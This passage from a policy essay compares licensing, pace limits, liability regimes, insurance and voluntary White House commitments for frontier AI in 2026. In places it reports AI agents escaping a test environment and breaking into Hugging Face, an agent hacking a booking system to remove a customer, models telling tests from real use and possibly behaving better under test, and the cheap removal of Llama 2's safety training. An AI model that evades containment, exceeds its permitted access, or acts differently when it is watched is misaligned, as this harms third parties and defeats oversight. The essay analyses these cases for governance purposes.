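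Testing a model before internal use addresses the gap left by a release license. An evaluator working at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have asked how well the company had sealed its test environment before it put the agents inside. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, so an official who orders such a test could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Federal evaluators would need rules for containing their own tests.

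Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. They see daily work that a visiting auditor would miss, and they don't depend on the operator for their pay. But they may come to share the outlook of the people they work with, a risk the commission reduces by limiting how long an inspector may stay at one plant. AI adds a difficulty that nuclear plants mostly lack, because a good evaluator could triple their salary by joining the company they evaluate.

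### Limits on the pace of AI research

The SAFE draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would let an official act on figures about such research, while the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only collect them.

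In the wording they quote, companies specify the bounds, so much depends on whether CAISI can reject loose ones. The bounds could take several forms. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

A bound on capabilities needs a measure of capability. METR, for instance, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Suppose a lab's best model manages 10-hour tasks in January and the bound allows that figure to double every six months, so no model may exceed 20 hours before July. If a half-trained model already reaches 20 hours in March, the lab has to stop the training run or leave the model unused until July. This measure is at least close to what people worry about. But the lab learns that it has broken the limit only after building the ability, and it has a reason not to test the model thoroughly.

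A limit on inputs is easier to check in advance. For example, a lab with 100,000 chips might be allowed to use only 20,000 of them for AI-run research, and an inspector could check this against logs of what each chip is doing. California's proposed cap on self-improvement works roughly this way. Focal News reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced it.

The choice of input matters because a bound on training compute alone doesn't limit gains from better methods. Suppose the bound lets training compute double each year, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. The lab's effective progress is then fourfold a year. If AI systems that do research speed up the work until methods improve eightfold a year, effective progress becomes sixteenfold, and the lab is still within its bound. A limit meant for self-improving AI therefore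 has to count the chips that run these systems as well as the chips that train the next model. Someone must also decide what counts as AI research, since a coding assistant that fixes an engineer's script is helping to build AI too, and a lab could describe a lot of automated work as assistance.

The oversight power may be the simplest to apply, though "meaningful" would need a numerical definition. If AI agents propose 10,000 experiments a day and a lab employs 50 people to approve them, each person must make 200 decisions. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under two and a half minutes per decision, which makes approval closer to a formality than a review. A rule could set a minimum time per decision, or require approval only for experiments above some size. Either would tie the speed of research to the number of competent people available, which is presumably the intention.

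Bounds of this kind slow useful progress along with dangerous progress, and they don't apply to labs in other countries. The case for them is that evaluators can't test each generation of models properly if the previous generation builds it in a few weeks.

### Eighteen months

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the main duties would begin on January 1, 2029. Emergency halting powers would be available almost immediately, so during the delay the government could stop a model it already knew to be dangerous but would have no routine way of finding one. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would be about eleven times bigger by the time the standards applied.

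A new regulator would need time, however, to hire people, write standards and take comments on them, and hurried definitions can cause trouble for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A staggered start would be a reasonable compromise. Evaluators could start observing labs within a few months, since that doesn't require a finished standard, and the duty to pass a test could begin once the standard was ready.

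### The Senate's draft and a blocked bill

In September 2026 three senators were in talks on a different bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would apply to the most capable models, which Reuters associated with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge a block in federal court.

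The negotiators published no text and had not agreed on how strong the blocking power should be. They also disagreed over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, which would exclude loss of control if he meant that list to be complete.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate on September 16. They asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", for mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. The last request conflicted with the negotiators' plan to override state AI laws. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that the chance to act before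 the November elections had essentially gone.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | IVOs | Government evaluators inside companies | IVOs | Disputed |
| What can stop a release | No approval | Failure to meet federal standards; a block by the Commerce Secretary | Government power to block dangerous models | Government power to block, with a court challenge |
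| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Overridden |
| Backers | Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats, one Republican | Trahan (Democrat) | Two Republicans, one Democrat |

Other senators tried to pass two AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Republicans blocked these attempts in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On September 29, the day AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have required review of frontier models.

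One senator's objection doesn't show how the other 99 would have voted. The objector can fairly argue that a rule this significant deserves a hearing, but the usual committee process had also stalled because Cruz had canceled his committee's planned drafting session before the August recess.

The December texts are best read as preparation for the next Congress. The current one ends on January 3, 2027, and unpassed bills lapse with it, so Schiff will have to introduce MONITOR again. Democrats will then control Congress, which *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Licensing would probably still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

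### Why approve models before release?

Supporters of approval before release argue that some harms can't be undone. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, a regulator can fine the company afterward, but the fine does nothing for the people infected. A review that wrongly holds up a harmless model delays its use by some weeks. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting on these grounds. Sexton concedes that the catastrophes are still theoretical but notes that models already have the abilities that could lead to them, especially in hacking.

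Sexton also notes that the United States has long checked products that affect public health and safety before they are sold. New drugs, nuclear reactors and airliner designs all need approval first, and an airline can't avoid this by promising to publish a report if a new type of plane crashes.

Critics reply that drugs and reactors have specific uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. They are right that no agency could examine every use, but a licensing law doesn't have to require that. Examiners could check only whether a model helps with mass-casualty weapons, attacks infrastructure or escapes control. These risks are few enough to test for, though the tests are immature.

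### How long would approval take?

Approval times in other industries vary widely. The last column of the table below shows how much frontier training compute would grow during each wait if it kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

| Decision | Application | Outcome | Wait | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency authorization of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine | November 20, 2020 | December 11, 2020 | 21 days | 10% |
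| Full approval of the same vaccine | May 2021 | August 2021 | About 3 months | 1.5 times |
| License for two reactors at Plant Vogtle, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | Nearly 4 years | About 500 times |

A wait as long as Vogtle's would amount to a ban, because the model would be obsolete by the time the license arrived. The FDA's normal target for a new kind of drug, about a year from application to decision, would also be too slow for companies that replace their models every few months. Anyone who wants licensing rather than a ban should therefore want a time limit measured in weeks.

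The vaccine case suggests that this is possible. The FDA moved quickly partly because it had agreed on the design of the trials in advance and followed the work as it progressed. Evaluators stationed inside a lab could do the same and finish most of the review by the time training ended. But the FDA also had thousands of staff and could put other work aside because of the emergency. An AI regulator would have to treat every release as urgent, and probably many updates too. If ten companies each submitted six models or major updates a year, the regulator would have to make 60 decisions, more than one a week.

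More funding can speed up a regulator. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs then fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The fees also made the agency somewhat dependent on the industry's money.

### Capture

Some critics saw Altman's 2023 request as an attempt to keep out competitors. A company with hundreds of lawyers can get through a licensing process that would put a start-up out of business, and incumbents usually know more than anyone else about how to design the tests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly argued that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

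A high threshold answers part of this objection, because a start-up that can't afford a frontier training run would not need a license. Supporters can also argue that companies have even more influence without a regulator, since they then write the rules themselves. But the regulator could still check models poorly, and a license based on weak checks may be worse than none because the public trusts it. The Federal Aviation Administration gave the Boeing 737 MAX its legally required certification in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes later killed 346 people.

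SAFE's government evaluators would reduce this danger more than MONITOR's private ones, provided Congress paid them well enough to stay.

### Political misuse

A government can use the power to withhold approval for purposes unrelated to safety. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) circulated an Axios report on a standoff between the Trump administration and Anthropic over the government's access to the company's models. The dispute involved the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If Anthropic had needed federal approval to release its next model, the administration could have delayed the application until the company gave way. It could also have approved a model from a company it favored with little scrutiny.

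Both bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a Secretary whom the president can dismiss. The usual protections are a published standard, written reasons, a firm deadline and access to a court. These work fairly well against an open refusal but less well against endless requests for more information. Kelsey used such requests, and an official with worse motives could use them just as easily. A judge would also hesitate to overrule an agency on whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that won its case a year later would have lost most of the model's value.

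Rejecting a licensing law wouldn't remove political pressure on AI companies, though. A president who already claims great power over them can use that power informally, with no set standard or deadline. A good statute might give officials less room for abuse than they have now, but that depends on clauses that sponsors tend to write last.

### No settled test to pass

Licensing requires someone to define what counts as passing. There is no agreed threshold for how much help with a weapon is too much, and a model may pass only because the testers did not look hard enough. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a transcript of a test from one of ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model might therefore behave better because it is being tested.

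Supporters can point out that drug regulation also began before its tests were settled. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether a drug worked, but the FDA didn't define that phrase until 1970. Even so, the requirement gave companies a reason to run better trials. Scientists in 1962 already knew how to run a controlled trial, though, while no equivalent method exists yet for testing the risk of losing control of an AI system.

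A regulator could begin with what it can measure, such as whether the developer has secured its weights and whether novices get further with a weapons task when the model helps them. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, it might have to rely on the developer's argument that the model is safe, and look as hard as it can for flaws in that argument. This takes judgment, so two evaluators could reach different decisions. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous the next models are, which the test is also meant to determine.

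### Open-weight models

Licensing is hardest on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can accept conditions, such as watching for misuse or withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. Nobody can enforce those conditions on downloaded copies. The regulator would have to judge an open model by what it could do without its safeguards, because removing them is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

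An open model could therefore fail review even if the same model would pass behind a company's interface. Opponents see this as effectively a ban on open frontier models. Universities, small companies and independent safety researchers rely on open weights because they can inspect and modify them, and a ban would leave the best models with a few licensed firms. Supporters answer that most open models would stay below the threshold, and that advance approval is most valuable when nobody can reverse a release.

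Foreign models are a problem for both sides. An American license can't stop a lab in China from publishing weights, and Americans could download them. Refusing approval to an American model that is no more capable than one already available would not make anyone safer.

One solution is to judge a model by the danger it adds to what people can already download. The EU's code of practice similarly relaxes security requirements for a model weaker than a published one. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, assessed added risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though the models it considered are now far out of date. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Under an added-risk standard, a regulator would block only open models stronger than those already available.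 The permitted level would rise each time a foreign lab published something stronger, however dangerous that release was.

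## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Under a liability rule, a company can release a model without prior approval, but if the model harms someone, that person can sue and a court can make the company pay. The prospect of lawsuits forces the developer to work out what a safe model looks like, which a regulator would have to know beforehand under a licensing system. The developer usually has better information about this than any regulator.

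The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best assured when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). But it is doubtful that existing law makes them liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the same report that an AI agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

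### What a claimant has to prove

Most injury cases rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable with a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

> cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

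Suppose sealing a lab's test network would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million break-in from 6% to 1%. Sealing it would prevent $5 million in losses on average, more than it costs, so the lab would be negligent not to do it. If the work cost $8 million instead, the lab would not be negligent if it left the network unsealed, and the victims would bear their own losses.

Product liability is about the product rather than the company's conduct. The claimant must show that a defective design or the lack of a necessary warning caused the harm. In many states, proving a design defect means describing a reasonable alternative, such as the same agent with a limit on which computers it can contact. In practice, this is close to proving negligence. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

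Under strict liability, the claimant need only show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. A company that blasts rock pays for its neighbors' broken windows however careful it was. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that such a rule would move the risk from society to the companies seeking revenue from AI. But American courts reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and they consider how useful the activity is. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would apply it to AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Congress or a state legislature would probably have to change the law first.

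The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a careful company still causes harm. Hawthorne raises this problem for AI agents in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care can't remove the risk, a negligence rule leaves third parties to bear the remaining losses. It also gives a lab that runs each dangerous test carefully no reason to run fewer of them. Under strict liability, the lab would have to pay for any harm its tests caused despite that care, so it might drop the least useful tests.

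A company in Hugging Face's position could argue that a reasonable lab would have watched its agents more closely after switching off their safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the agents escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about. A court would have little established practice to judge OpenAI's conduct against, because so few labs have run tests like this. Under strict liability, the court could assess the cost of the damage without deciding whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

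### Models that act on their own, and users who misuse them

In law, a defendant's conduct causes harm only if the harm would not have happened without it and the connection between the two is not too remote. Developers might argue that an agent's choices are so unpredictable that the connection is too remote. Herbosch (2025) disputes this argument in *Liability for AI Agents*. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not each step that led to it. A company that tests hacking agents can foresee hacking, even if it can't predict which server they will attack.

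A claimant also doesn't always need to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care.

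A foreseeability test can also reward ignorance, because a lab that never looks for a dangerous ability can later claim it had no warning. A duty of care therefore has to require labs to look for such abilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a duty of care for frontier developers and draws on the nuclear industry, where governance rules are meant to prevent "strategic overlooking" of risks.

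Laws that require intent are harder to apply to AI agents. The main US hacking statute requires it, and courts don't recognize intent in an AI agent. An employer usually pays when an employee wrongs someone at work, but the employee must first have done something legally wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally can't make that finding about an actor without legal status. It proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. That works well for a chatbot that promises a discount, but less well when the legal wrong depends on somebody's state of mind.

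Misuse raises the opposite difficulty, because a human is guilty but usually can't pay. If someone poisons a reservoir with a model's help, the developer is the only party the victims could sue that can pay damages, but courts often treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. LawAI told Senate leaders that existing law would therefore do too little to deter malicious misuse. A light-touch federal framework described by The Fulcrum would relieve developers of all responsibility for third-party misuse. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's position, unless creators are to be liable only for what their models do unprompted.

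Most real cases will fall somewhere between these two. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying AI model all contributed to the harm. One of two model state bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let the victim collect full damages from any liable party. The liable parties would then split the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

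### What courts have decided

As of December 2025, no court had ruled on liability in the chatbot cases, according to the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), a blog by lawyers who represent manufacturers. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case after her 14-year-old son, who had long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claim go ahead. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists this decision among the first signs of courts treating AI systems as products. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

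Courts have reached different conclusions about whether AI companies are liable for false statements their systems make. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT's answers might be wrong. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users know not to trust them blindly. A Canadian suit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely called a sex offender, was still pending when Schneier wrote about these cases that month.

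OpenAI faced a dozen suits in August 2026 over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance. All these disputes concern what a chatbot or search engine told people. Suits over agents that attack third parties have barely begun, although more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its documents on the Hugging Face break-in.

Victims of such attacks may also struggle to put a price on the harm. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, and it isn't obvious what a leaked image is worth. Copyright law avoids this problem by setting a range of damages for each work, but no such range exists for a hacked database. The copyright range helps explain why Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for using pirated copies.

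### Harms larger than the firm

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a firm worth $100 billion can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. If a precaution costing $3 billion would remove the risk, it would be worth buying for society, but the firm would lose money by buying it.

Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the firm goes bankrupt at the same point under any liability rule. The problem is smaller for a company such as Alphabet, which is worth trillions, but any large company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

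In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The firm would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages could not be collected, while it still exists and has money. Weil makes the general case for changing the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

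In the example, $9 billion of expected loss is uncollectible. If the same conduct has a 30% chance of causing a near-catastrophe first, the right punitive award is $9 billion divided by 0.3, or $30 billion. A firm worth $100 billion could pay that. If the chance is only 5%, the award has to be $180 billion, which the firm could not pay in full.

The award also depends on two probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. Expert witnesses could honestly disagree about the chance of catastrophe by more than a factor of ten, and a jury that put it at 0.1% instead of 1% would cut the award from $30 billion to $3 billion.

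American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. For a break-in that caused $5 million in damage, that suggests a ceiling of about $45 million. But in 1993 the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm. Weil would also have to persuade courts or legislatures to allow punitive damages without the usual proof of malice or recklessness.

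### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for a distant risk every year. If the 1% risk were annual and the law made the firm buy $300 billion of cover, insurers would charge at least $3 billion a year. A lab that halved its risk could save $1.5 billion a year, so it would have a reason to let the insurer's inspectors in.

No insurer could currently write such a policy. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. That money also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss.

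Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In late 2025 several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Insurers worry most that one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. They normally rely on their customers' accidents being mostly unrelated.

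Other companies have started to sell insurance for AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for those that pass. Supporters of compulsory insurance hope insurers would behave roughly like this, but the cover now on sale is for losses in the millions rather than the billions.

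The nuclear industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and its current version works in layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country pays into a common fund, up to about $166 million per reactor.
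3. Above the resulting total of about $16 billion, the operators' liability ends, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

The pool gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, they set up a body that inspects plants and shares its findings among them. Rival AI labs currently have little reason to help each other avoid accidents, but they would have one if they shared the cost of those accidents.

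But the nuclear pool draws on more than ninety reactors, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five labs each pledged $20 billion, they would raise $100 billion, a tenth of the loss in the example. The cap also means operators ignore damage beyond it, and critics have long called it a subsidy. An AI version would need a much higher cap or none, and lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a single accident when copies of one model fail in many places.

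### The texts compared

| Text | Rule on liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Discussion draft |
| CLAIM Act | Developers are liable for harm their agents cause, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | No text published by mid-September |
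| AI LEAD Act | Product liability applies to AI systems | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| RISE Act | Developers that disclose enough are immune from some claims | Introduced June 2025, not passed |
| California's SB 813 | As introduced, certified developers gain a defense in court | Enacted in 2026 as a system for credentialing IVOs |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software pay without proof of fault | National laws due by December 9, 2026 |
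| EU AI Liability Directive | Courts presume causation in some claims based on fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Hashim and colleagues reasonably call the SAFE draft's liability rules ambitious. Someone whose systems an agent attacked would have a claim even if they had never bought or used the model. But the rules' reach depends heavily on whose intention counts. If a user orders an agent to break into a bank, the developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the user intended the action.

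Representative Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act has a similar aim. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a week earlier has a weaker rule. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so a victim might do better under ordinary negligence law. The bill may matter more for criminal law, where it would clarify that hacking penalties apply to AI companies and to people who deploy an agent to commit crimes. At the same hearing, law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability.

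The Senate negotiators' duty of care would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports. This would put a negligence standard into statute, so developers could no longer dispute that they owe strangers any care. A claimant would still have to show what a careful lab would have done. The negotiators would also need to decide whether victims can sue under the duty or only the government can enforce it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft has a broader duty that covers foreseeable harm and applies to deployers as well as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

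The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, is more specific. It would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants sue over defective design, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and states could keep stronger protections. In the text on congress.wiki, a claimant alleging defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution". That wording suits a case in which a chatbot harms a teenager, but not the break-ins of 2026, because a lab testing its own model hasn't sold or distributed it.

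### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company that meets set conditions from some lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would give developers immunity for errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI tools. In return, developers would have to publish how the model works, what instructions shape its behavior and where it is known to fail. Reckless or dishonest developers would lose the protection. The bill is designed for cases where a trained professional can catch the model's mistakes, so it has little bearing on AI agents that harm strangers.

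The original version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defense against certain claims for injury and property damage. Companies would then have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

Illinois lawmakers considered a much broader shield in SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, according to *WIRED*. A developer would not have been liable for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or for $1 billion in property damage, if it had published the required safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly. This gets the incentives backward, because developers would have kept full liability for small accidents but not for the disasters they are least able to pay for.

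A narrower safe harbor is easier to defend, because companies will adopt good practices faster if doing so protects them in court. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some state bills that would protect companies that follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk. But a fixed checklist also protects a company that knows about a danger the list omits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares such protections with fault-based liability and no-fault compensation, and favors combining all three. The United States already has a no-fault fund for certain vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose and doesn't require victims to prove that anyone was careless.

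### Europe's two directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

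Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not have used it, because it is a company. The directive is an improvement for consumers but does little about an agent that attacks businesses.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants in fault-based cases by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The break-ins have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei about the gap the withdrawal left and the case for a new European law. Part of the debate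 is who should be liable for harm during testing, before a product is on the market.

### Slow courts and lost innovation

Lawsuits can take decades. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the punitive damages until 2008, when it cut them from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. An AI company could release dozens of models in that time. LawAI warned senators that courts may also respond slowly because they can decide only the case in front of them.

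Slow payment weakens deterrence but doesn't remove it, since companies settle early and insurers charge for risks they expect. Litigation can also uncover more than voluntary disclosure, because a court can order a defendant to hand over its records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could limit what outside investigators examined.

Critics of the AI LEAD Act worry more about innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The Institute for Law & AI answers this kind of objection in a commentary on SB 1047, arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete because developers don't collect all the benefits they create. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefits for society and $2 billion of expected harm, but its developer earns only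 $1 billion. The model is worth having, but a strictly liable developer would not release it. A rule limited to catastrophic harm would reduce this problem, since most useful models would carry little risk of it.

### Open weights

The problem is worst for developers who give their models away, because they earn little from each copy and can't control how people use it. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would nevertheless make a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. The liability would last five years and cover harm from modified versions. The bill would exempt businesses and universities that build on the model, and it would void contracts that pass the developer's liability on to others.

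Some developers would stop publishing weights if they were liable for other people's modifications for five years. Supporters can argue that this is the right result if the expected harm exceeds the benefit, because publishing the weights doesn't reduce the harm. The EU directive is more lenient and exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Neither approach does much to help victims of a foreign lab that has no assets where they live. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to register a legal agent in the United States, which would give victims someone to sue but wouldn't guarantee that they could collect damages.

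### After the worst case

Liability has no direct effect on the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or pay. A lab that cared only about money would treat extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. Weil's punitive damages are meant to reduce this risk by penalizing the smaller accidents that might come first, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that some warnings do come. But a model that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop would cause no near-catastrophe for a court to punish, so only a rule that applies before the harm could help.

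## The White House accord: voluntary commitments with dates

A government can also ask AI companies for promises without an act of Congress or a lawsuit. The Trump administration did this twice in 2026. In June, the president ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. In September, he and six companies signed an accord on safety controls, and in December the companies agreed on dates for it.

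### Reviews under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well a model can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, uses the test results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get it before the public does.

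The order selects models by ability instead of training compute, so it could cover an efficient model that falls below every compute threshold. However, hacking is the only ability that counts, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The order allows the government up to 30 days to review a model before the developer gives it to trusted partners. News reports usually describe this as a review of up to 30 days before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. A model that the government received on March 1 might reach the partners on March 31 and the public in April or August. The order has no provision for what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it gives developers no right to sue if a review drags on.

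The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. The largest companies at least attended a White House meeting about it in early August. Start-ups can't plan a launch around a threshold they don't know, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were private.

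There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train a model to pass published tests and attackers could learn what the government is looking for. The case for secrecy about how trusted partners are chosen is weaker, because early access gives them a commercial advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish the selection criteria. It also objects to the NSA director both setting and applying the threshold, and proposes federally funded research centers as outside assessors.

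### How voluntary the reviews are

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. A commentary published by Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, which the order does not invoke.

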